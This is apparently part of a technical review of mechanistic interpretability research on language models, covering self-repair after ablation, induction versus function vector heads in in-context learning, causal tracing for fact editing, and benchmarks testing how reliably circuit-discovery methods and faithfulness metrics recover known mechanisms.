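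Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to doses of +1, 0 and −1 only. At λ = −1 the line gives almost exactly zero, and the measured value was 0.02. They then ran the experiment at +½ and −½, where the results differed from the line by at most 2.1% of the range of the neuron's responses.

The line no longer fits when the core's activation goes well beyond the two natural values. At λ = −7, it predicts a contribution of 2.39 logits, but the measured value was 1.44. Ahmad and colleagues therefore limit their claim about the law to doses between −1 and +1.

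Most directions fitted a straight line less closely than this neuron did. Across all 81 directions, the lines predicted the responses at half doses with a median error of about 9% of each direction's range, and explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the responses change smoothly with dose, and evidence against components staying idle until the damage passes some threshold. It is weaker evidence that the responses are linear, because the half doses lie between doses used in the fit, and interpolating between the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error.

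The weights provide separate evidence that these connections exist before any ablation. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which the direction reads the residual stream. The closer the match, the larger the gain tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't predict the sign of the gain, so it can't identify a direction as a counterweight. It also predicts how much a direction contributes in the intact model about as well as it predicts the gain, so this evidence can't separate the two.

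### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using heads that other researchers had chosen. They varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 over 300 pairs of prompts and measured ten heads in the last two layers. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the largest gain, −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, did not follow the law because its response curved. When they fixed head 10.7 at its swapped value along with the core, the response of head 11.10 became almost straight, so much of the core's influence on head 11.10 evidently passed through head 10.7.

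They conclude from this that the backup behaviour in the IOI task is the release of a coupling that is already active in the intact model. The conclusion is convincing for head 10.7, but less so for the backup heads, because their measure hides a difference between the two kinds of head. The three-component network from earlier shows why. Suppose that A writes 4 on one prompt and −4 on its partner. Suppressor S then writes −2 and 2, while backup B writes 0 and 4. S opposes A on the first prompt while B is inactive, yet subtracting the second value from the first gives −4 for both. Since E depends only on this difference, S and B get the same contribution and the same gain. The law correctly describes how both respond to A, but we need their direct effects on each prompt to see that S was already suppressing the answer on the first prompt and B was not.

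The law explains the anti-erasure seen in earlier work, since a neuron that subtracts 0.7 of whatever a head adds is a counterweight. It also explains some of the noise. A resampled value may leave the core's signal almost intact or swap it, so the same counterweight may seem to do nothing on one draw and a great deal on the next. But Rushing and Nanda also saw self-repair vary across tokens of ordinary text, which have no matched partner with the opposite answer, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't test the law on such text.

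The law also doesn't account for layer normalisation. In three models, Ahmad and colleagues checked how much of the change in their strongest counterweights could come from rescaling, and found at most 4.5%. This is compatible with the figure of around 30% for single heads, because they were replacing one signal with another, which need not shorten the residual stream, whereas an ablation often does. They say their check doesn't carry over to interventions that delete a component.

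They also acknowledge that the law doesn't describe components that have almost no gain in the intact model and become active only after an ablation, and that their results don't rule out such components. Their evidence for the four larger models comes from one true/false task, in which they read the verdict at a single token. Because they selected directions with legible outputs, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the network. Fixed opposition seems to be a common cause of self-repair, and probably the main one in this task, but Rushing and Nanda seem to have been right to expect more than one cause.

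### Removing groups of heads together

If later heads compensate for the loss of the name movers, removing both should expose the damage. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, did this with three groups of heads in GPT-2 small: the three name movers, the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers. The experiment used 128 pairs of names in eight prompt conditions (four wordings, each with the names in either order). The table gives changes in the logit difference.

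| Groups removed | Name movers alone | Other group alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups (original wording) | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.81 | −1.87 |
| Name movers and negative name movers (average, mean ablation) | −0.30 | +2.27 | +1.97 | +0.14 |

The last two columns differ, so the groups don't act independently. The damage from removing the name movers depends on which other heads are present. It is 1.87 − 0.35 = 1.52 logits when the backups are already gone, compared with 0.46 when they are present. It is 2.27 − 0.14 = 2.13 logits when the negative name movers are already gone, compared with 0.30 when they are present. The negative name movers therefore offset about six sevenths of the damage by suppressing the right name less after the name movers are removed.

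Erramilli measures an interaction as the gap between the last two columns. It averaged 1.83 logits for the negative name movers and 1.08 for the backups across all eight conditions. With zero ablation, the values were 1.68 and 1.27. The interaction was larger for the negative heads in every condition and with both methods, although there are only two of them and eight backups. So more of the model's resilience on this task comes from reduced suppression than from backup heads taking over the copying of the name.

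This result need not conflict with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attribute to copy suppression, because the two measure different things. Interactions between pairs of groups don't explain all of self-repair. After accounting for all three pairs, Erramilli found a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits with mean ablation and 0.60 with zero ablation.

The interactions also help to predict the results of ablations that nobody has tried. Erramilli removed 239 combinations of these heads on one template, fitted models to some of the results and predicted the rest. A model that added up the effects of the three groups explained 75% of the variance. Including the interaction between name movers and backups raised this to 77%, while including the one between name movers and negative name movers instead raised it to 89%. Including all three pairwise interactions raised it to 91%. The groups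 came from earlier circuit analysis, which therefore supplied the interaction terms that the additive model lacked.

### Whether a compensated component is important

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that would compensate if that layer were ablated. The IOI results suggest that we should separate three questions we conflate when we call a component "important".

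The name movers are important to how the intact model gets its answer, even though removing them does almost no damage. The backups contribute little to that answer and, in causal terms, are preempted by the name movers.

How much a model needs a component depends on which other components are intact. GPT-2 small hardly needs the name movers as long as the other heads can respond, but it needs them much more once the backups or the negative name movers are removed. An ablation result therefore reflects both the component and the rest of the network. To isolate the component's own contribution, researchers can measure its direct effect or also remove the components they suspect of compensating.

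For someone who wants to eliminate a behaviour, a third question is whether the network can still produce it some other way. The backups then matter as much as the name movers, even though they do almost nothing on the original task. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether released counterweights also explain why models partly recover behaviour that researchers have tried to remove, such as refusing requests or recalling particular facts.

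## When behavioural tests corrected an account of the internals

Circuit evidence changed how researchers read an ablation score in the work on head 10.7 and on self-repair. Later behavioural tests have also sometimes corrected circuit accounts, by showing that a real mechanism inside a model contributes little to the behaviour researchers assumed it produced. The best-studied example is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

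### Induction heads

People use the term "in-context learning" for two different things. One is few-shot learning, where the prompt gives worked examples. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should continue with "Cairo". The other is the general tendency of language models to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because they have more text to go on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses this broader sense and compares the model's prediction error at two positions. With the sign arranged so that higher is better, the measure is

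token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

where L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head raises the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each position the identity of the token before it. When the model reads "Mrs" for a second time, the induction head can find the earlier "Dursley" because "Mrs" is recorded at that position. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, Anthropic's models became better at completing repeated names as they acquired induction heads, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted another "Dursley".

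The induction-head circuit was well understood in small models, but the evidence for its importance came mostly from training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models can't place one head after another, so they can't form induction heads, and they never showed the rise. The researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token. With this change, even one-layer models showed the rise, and deeper models showed it sooner. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference.

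The evidence was weaker for large models. The researchers did not ablate their full-scale models and described their evidence there as mainly correlational. They also warned that something else developing in the same period, such as a general ability to combine layers, might cause both changes. Still, they suggested that induction heads might match similar tokens as well as identical ones, in which case the same mechanism could explain much of few-shot learning too.

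### Function vector heads

Two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, later described a different mechanism. If researchers average the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate antonyms, then add that average to the model's activations on a prompt without antonyms, the model tends to answer with an antonym. The average, called a function vector, compactly encodes the task, and the heads that supply it are called function vector heads.

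Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head two scores:

- For the induction score, they ran the model on a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same sequence again. They measured how much attention the head paid, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first copy.
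- For the function vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples so that it no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how far the model's prediction of the right answer recovered.

Induction heads were defined as the top 2% of heads by induction score, and function vector heads as the top 2% by function vector score. In seven models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score. Anyone who ablates induction heads without checking their function vector scores will also remove heads that carry information about the task.

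### Ablating one kind and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to select the function vector heads. They first removed heads strictly by rank. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads. The two effects converged as they removed more heads, perhaps because the two sets overlapped more.

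They therefore repeated the experiment, leaving the top 2% of function vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy by about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. Zero ablation and replacement with another head's output supported the same conclusion.

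The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models of 345 million parameters or more, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work had reached a different conclusion:

1. The token-loss difference doesn't track few-shot accuracy closely. They consider this the most important reason.
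2. Earlier ablations had not separated induction heads from function vector heads. Some of the damage attributed to induction probably came from heads that scored high on both.
3. Much of the earlier work used small models. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favours the function vector heads, because they were selected for their effect on few-shot answers, while the induction heads were selected for where they attend. We would therefore expect removing function vector heads to reduce few-shot accuracy more, even on new tasks. This could exaggerate the gap between the groups, but it doesn't explain why removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones.

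Exclusion could also hide a contribution from induction if function vector heads use induction as one step in a longer computation. Yin and Steinhardt argue against this because function vector heads with low induction scores were still important when ablated.

They also tracked the heads as the seven Pythia models trained. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. They found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head. They therefore conjectured that induction heads help function vector heads form, and suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

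### Training a model not to copy

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with one billion parameters on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they ignored the prediction error on any token that completed a repeated pair, such as "Dursley" the second time "Mrs Dursley" appears. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the training signal and removed most of the reward for copying. They called the method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

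The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below the normal model's. Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't alone explain the gap. After 5,000 training steps, a control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The HAPAX model also had fewer induction heads. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads exceeded an induction score of 80% at some point in training, compared with one of the HAPAX model's.

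The HAPAX model still developed few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of copying it from the prompt. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for HAPAX. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. When the researchers chose examples that didn't contain the right answer, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose to 22.1%, while the normal model's fell to 15.1% because part of its apparent skill had been copying.

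Function vector heads developed in the HAPAX model too, and ablation showed that they mattered for these tasks. Function vector heads can therefore form without a surge of induction heads. Induction heads may still play a smaller role in their development, since HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, and the main comparison used one training run for each method.

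The experiment gives the clearest evidence that the token-loss difference mostly measures how well a model copies earlier text. The measure jumped early in the normal model's training and got worse during HAPAX training, even as few-shot accuracy improved. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that the model could not have predicted by copying, the normal model's jump disappeared and the two models had similar scores.

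### More induction without better learning

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. During training they mixed in short sequences of 20 random tokens, repeated once. They placed these sequences before up to half of the natural texts at first, then gradually reduced that share to zero. All models of a given size received the same amount of computation.

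In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers in models trained with added repeated sequences than in models trained on natural text alone. Yet scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the added sequences made little difference at the smaller sizes, and the one-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. But that model also had more heads with positive induction scores than the other models of its size (12, compared with 6), which makes the comparison less informative about induction. The repeated sequences also replaced some natural text, and all the models trained on them were worse at predicting ordinary text.

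Sabry and Belz then ablated the strongest induction head in each layer and, separately, the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage change in score on the simple tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | Added copying: induction heads | Added copying: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
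| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

They conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction heads, while added copying produces heads that are easy to detect but partly redundant. The raw drops fit this reading, but if we subtract the effect of random ablation, the order reverses at 0.5 billion parameters, where the drop is 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 for added copying. Removing random heads also produced a 17% increase, which suggests a lot of noise. A firmer conclusion is that a high induction score doesn't show how much a model relies on a head.

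Removing induction heads hurt performance in Sabry and Belz's ablations, but this does not necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results. Sabry and Belz chose heads by their copying scores and did not exclude function vector heads. Several of their tasks also have answers that appear in the prompt, so copying should help.

### The part that survived

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion in three newly trained models based on a three-billion-parameter design. One was a standard transformer, one started with few layers and gained more by duplication, and one applied a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger reduction in the token-loss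 difference.

However, few-shot performance also fell when Kapl and colleagues removed a larger share of the induction heads, and it fell further in the two unusual models than in the standard one. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how a model was built as well as on its size. A possible reason is that ten of the duplicated model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication.

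Induction heads do what the original circuit analysis described, and their copying accounts for much of the advantage that models gain from a long text. But later tests overturned the claim that this copying also accounts for few-shot learning in larger models.

Models may learn arbitrary labels from a prompt through an abstract form of matching and copying. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced this process in three models with three to four billion parameters. A prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then ask for the label of a new sentence. Attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example into the position of its label. About ninety later heads in Qwen3-4B compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching label. Ablating twenty of them lowered the right label's log-probability relative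 to the wrong one's by 0.74 nats, while ablating random heads had almost no effect.

Gao and Gao describe these heads as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". Their behaviour resembles the looser matching that the Anthropic researchers proposed in 2022. But the standard induction score, which uses repeated random tokens, can miss this function. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 16 heads with the highest induction scores kept other heads from reading the labels, and ablating those 16 raised the margin for the right label by about a nat.

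*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a task where every example sum is one too high. Several heads seem to match the pattern as induction heads do, but they carry forward the operation "add one" instead of a token. Each head contributes a different piece of that operation. A sharp division between induction heads and function vector heads may therefore be too simple, even though the two scores usually identify different heads.

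Function vector heads may need a finer description as well. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined candidate heads in three Pythia models on two tasks that require inferring a rule from four examples. Some heads supported the right answer and others opposed it. Removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In Pythia-410M on one task, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability margin by 0.25 nats, removing the opposing ones raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. A group's average effect therefore doesn't show what each head does. We can't tell how many of Yin and Steinhardt's heads oppose the right answer, though, because Wang selected candidates by a different score, based on how much their direct effects depended on the examples' labels.

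### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Another correction concerns factual knowledge. Researchers would like to edit single facts in a model without retraining it, and it seems natural to find where the model stores a fact and change the weights there. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method called causal tracing to find the place. It is a form of denoising, and it has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
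2. Add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but restore the saved activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carry information about the answer.

Averaged over many facts, the largest effects for MLP blocks were in the early to middle layers. Meng and colleagues used this result to choose where their editing method, ROME, would act. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix in one MLP block, by default the block in layer 6 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. It works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

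Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each fact separately at nine different layers. For every layer they compared two quantities:

tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_intact − P_noised)

rewrite score = (Q_after − Q_before) / (1 − Q_before)

P is the probability of the true answer, and Q is the probability of the new, false answer that the edit should produce. Both quantities equal 1 when the intervention succeeds completely. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite by editing that layer.

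Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6 the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and a related method usually edit, yet editing those layers still worked.

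This result arose partly because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, yet the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

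The clearest positive relationship appeared when the model was fine-tuned to give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same situation as causal tracing. Even then, tracing added only about 3 points. Results were similar with a second set of facts, with GPT-2 XL, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

In Hase and colleagues' reading, causal tracing does show where a model carries a fact while processing a prompt, but that is a different question from where an edit would best change the answer. Because each layer adds to a running total, a strong edit in one layer may override information from others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They didn't test this explanation, and they noted a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so the place where information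 enters should matter.

Tracing had also usefully drawn attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. The test by Hase and colleagues doesn't challenge this. The mistake was to treat a pattern in averages as a guide to individual facts. Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion to short English statements of fact and to models no larger than GPT-J.

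### Editing research since 2025

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives a further reason to doubt that tracing can pick a layer, because it reports that the result changes with the wording. For the Eiffel Tower's location, tracing pointed to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third phrasing. These are only a few examples, but someone editing the model to change the fact for every phrasing would not know which layer to choose.

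*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much broader range of layers than tracing suggested. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a flaw peculiar to tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares profiles across layers, whereas they asked whether tracing predicts which facts are easy to edit at a given layer.

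Localisation may still help if it is more precise. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that selects and edits individual neurons. On one set of counterfactual statements, it changed the target facts more reliably than methods based on causal tracing and did less damage to similar but unrelated facts, though the generated text was somewhat less fluent. This supports choosing neurons for each fact, but it doesn't justify choosing a layer by causal tracing.

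### From a real mechanism to a wrong role

Induction heads do copy, and the activations found by causal tracing do carry facts. The errors came from inferences that the original experiments had not tested directly. Researchers assumed that what explained the token-loss difference would also explain few-shot accuracy, and that where they could restore an answer, they could also rewrite it. Both inferences were plausible because the quantities involved seemed to measure nearly the same thing.

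The correction for few-shot learning in larger models moved the main role from induction heads to function vector heads. For factual recall, the correction overturned only the advice about where to edit the model, and the MLP blocks kept the role that tracing had given them.

Behavioural tests alone also did not settle either case. Ablating induction heads by rank had made them look important for few-shot learning, and Yin and Steinhardt needed a separate score for function vector heads before their ablations could distinguish the two mechanisms. The success of ROME had made tracing look like a good guide to which layers to edit, and Hase and colleagues had to edit other layers to test this.

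## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

A circuit is a hypothesis, and an ordinary trained network has no known mechanism to check it against. Even the IOI circuit, the usual benchmark for new methods, is only what one careful investigation found. Researchers have therefore built networks whose mechanism they know in advance, to measure how often circuit evidence is right.

### Networks built from programs

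*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. Each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream.

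One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP block writes 1 at each position that holds an "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one, so after "xacx" the answer is 0.5. Anyone who proposes a circuit for this network can check it against the program.

Compiled networks don't look like trained ones, because most of their weights are zero. To build *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary transformers to follow such programs. They ran the program and the network on one input, replaced a variable in the program with its value on a second input, made the matching replacement in the network, and penalised any difference between the program's output and the network's. This alone would let parts of the network with no counterpart in the program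 affect the answer, so they also replaced the activations of those parts and penalised any change in the output. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit.

After training, resampling or mean-ablating a part outside the built-in circuit had little or no effect, but zeroing one sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean that the built-in circuits don't fully describe how the models work, or just that zero ablation is unreliable. Their training only stops the outside parts' outputs from varying with the task's inputs. Such a part can still output a constant that the rest of the network relies on, so even in these models the mechanism is not quite fully known.

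Most circuit methods rank connections by importance. When the circuit is known, researchers can score a ranking by the chance that it places a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5. On 16 of the networks, the search method ACDC scored significantly better than three of the four methods it was compared with. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between ACDC and one of those three.

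Mueller and colleagues trained a similar IOI network for their benchmark. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings averaged 0.44. Patching every connection exactly, one at a time, scored only 0.28, although the same method had found the most faithful IOI circuits on GPT-2 small by a narrow margin. They used fewer examples for this slow method, and they point out that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. One network is not enough to rank the methods, but the result is a reason not to treat exact measurements of single connections as the truth about a circuit.

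These networks are also tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) moves closer to real conditions by adding a behaviour to a pretrained model. During fine-tuning, the examples of that behaviour update only a chosen set of small added units. The researchers therefore know that the circuit lies within this set, but not which of its units produce the behaviour.

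### When a fast estimate is wrong

Large models have too many connections to patch each one, so many methods use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass through the network. Let M be the score, a the component's activation and δ the change that patching would make. Then

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

where ∇M, the gradient, is how fast the score changes as a changes slightly. The estimate assumes that the effect stays proportional all the way. Suppose a component writes 2 into a neuron whose output can't exceed 1. A slight change makes no difference, so the estimated effect is zero, but removing the component lowers the neuron's output by 1.

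*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of attribution patching in models with 124 million to nine billion parameters. The errors came mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and the shape of the patched component's activation function hardly predicted them. For the five most important components, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and 53% on factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Head 4.11, part of the IOI circuit, ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out.

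Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. They treat an estimate as suspect when the ratio of this term to the first estimate is above 0.3, and for head 4.11 it was 1.32. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error to 3% on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, but only to 49% on factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B. For that task, exact patching of the most important candidates remains safer.

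### The ablation partly defines the circuit

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which depends on how they remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87% faithfulness. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Resampling tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating every position tended to give lower scores than sparing the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations scored above 100%. Others scored below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, which removes connections and spares the specified positions, had a median well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the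 model much better on average than on many individual prompts.

In the compiled network for the program that counts "x" tokens, the choice of ablation changes the role that a test assigns to a connection. The direct connection from the input to the attention head carries only token positions. These are the same on every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection seems unnecessary, whereas it seems essential under zero ablation, which removes the position information.

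An earlier evaluation had counted this connection as part of the true circuit and found that three search methods based on resampling failed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the true circuit, and applied all three methods to connections, each recovered it perfectly. Knowing the whole program therefore isn't enough to determine which connections belong in the circuit. The answer also depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, which researchers decide, often without noticing, when they choose an ablation.

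### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness can pick the better of two circuits when both are already available. They gave each circuit S two scores:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit)

Q(S) = share of new prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer

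F is the faithfulness score, and higher values of both F and Q are better. They calculated F with resampling, mean or zero ablation of everything outside the circuit, but always used resampling for Q. A pair of circuits is misranked if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

Geng and colleagues used 14 tasks, ten from InterpBench networks and four with published circuits. The latter included the IOI task and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. For Greater-Than, Q is the share of answers that are valid, whether or not they match the model's. To test the score without using a search method, they edited the published and built-in circuits. They removed between one component and 75% of the components and added the same number from outside the circuit, so that every circuit for a task was the same size and neither circuit in a pair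 had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four published tasks. Switching to zero ablation raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is worse than chance. The circuit that F wrongly ranked higher had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation in comparisons of the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, misranking only 3.9% of pairs rather than 33.9%.

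On one InterpBench task, the built-in circuit matched 99.9% of the model's answers. With zero ablation, F still misranked 71.7% of the pairs that included this circuit. In those misranked pairs, the circuits that F ranked higher were worse by 61 points on average.

They then tested circuits that automated methods had found. The methods were ACDC, EAP (attribution patching for connections), EAP-IG (which averages the gradient over several points to reduce EAP's errors) and Edge-SP (which trains a mask over the connections). The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs on the four published tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in Q for those pairs in percentage points.

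| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Even with resampling, F misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Scores based on the logit difference or on probabilities did about as badly as KL divergence. But the losses with resampling were small, averaging two points or less. Most of these errors involve circuits that reproduce the model's answers almost equally well, and some could be noise, since each task had 100 test prompts. The large losses came mostly from zero ablation and from heavily edited circuits.

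### Restoring the missing context

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". The components in a circuit still compute normally during the test, but some of their inputs are now values from another prompt, averages or zeros. A circuit may score well because it is robust to these unnatural inputs, even if it performs less of the intact model's computation.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that F misranked on two separate sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of these connections on one set of prompts, then tested the successful ones on the other set. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection corrected F's ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups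 of connections, typically those leading into a single component, was enough.

This is good evidence that the replaced inputs contributed to the errors. The repaired cases include 49 of the 50 that had used resampling, so activations from real prompts can also distort a circuit's context. But one success in up to 50 attempts counted as a repair, so the figure of 96 shows that a repair nearly always exists but doesn't show that restoring signals usually helps. Restoration also isn't a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

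### A behavioural standard of correctness

Q compares answers, so it is itself a behavioural test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can give the model's answers without containing the model's mechanism. For example, backup B in the three-component network would score perfectly on Q if tested alone, although it is idle while the network is intact.

The misranking rates therefore show how often faithfulness disagrees with another measure of behaviour. The rate at which ranking by faithfulness leads to the wrong mechanism could be higher or lower.

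The InterpBench results suggest that the difference matters in practice. On nine of the ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the network more often on average than the built-in circuit did, and on the tenth both scored 100%. If Q measured correctness, these circuits would be better accounts of the network than the mechanism its designers trained into it. Part of this result may have a harmless explanation. To run the built-in circuits in their test, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component, which turned 30 connections into 587 for one task. Many of the 587 may do nothing, so two circuits could differ only in idle connections.

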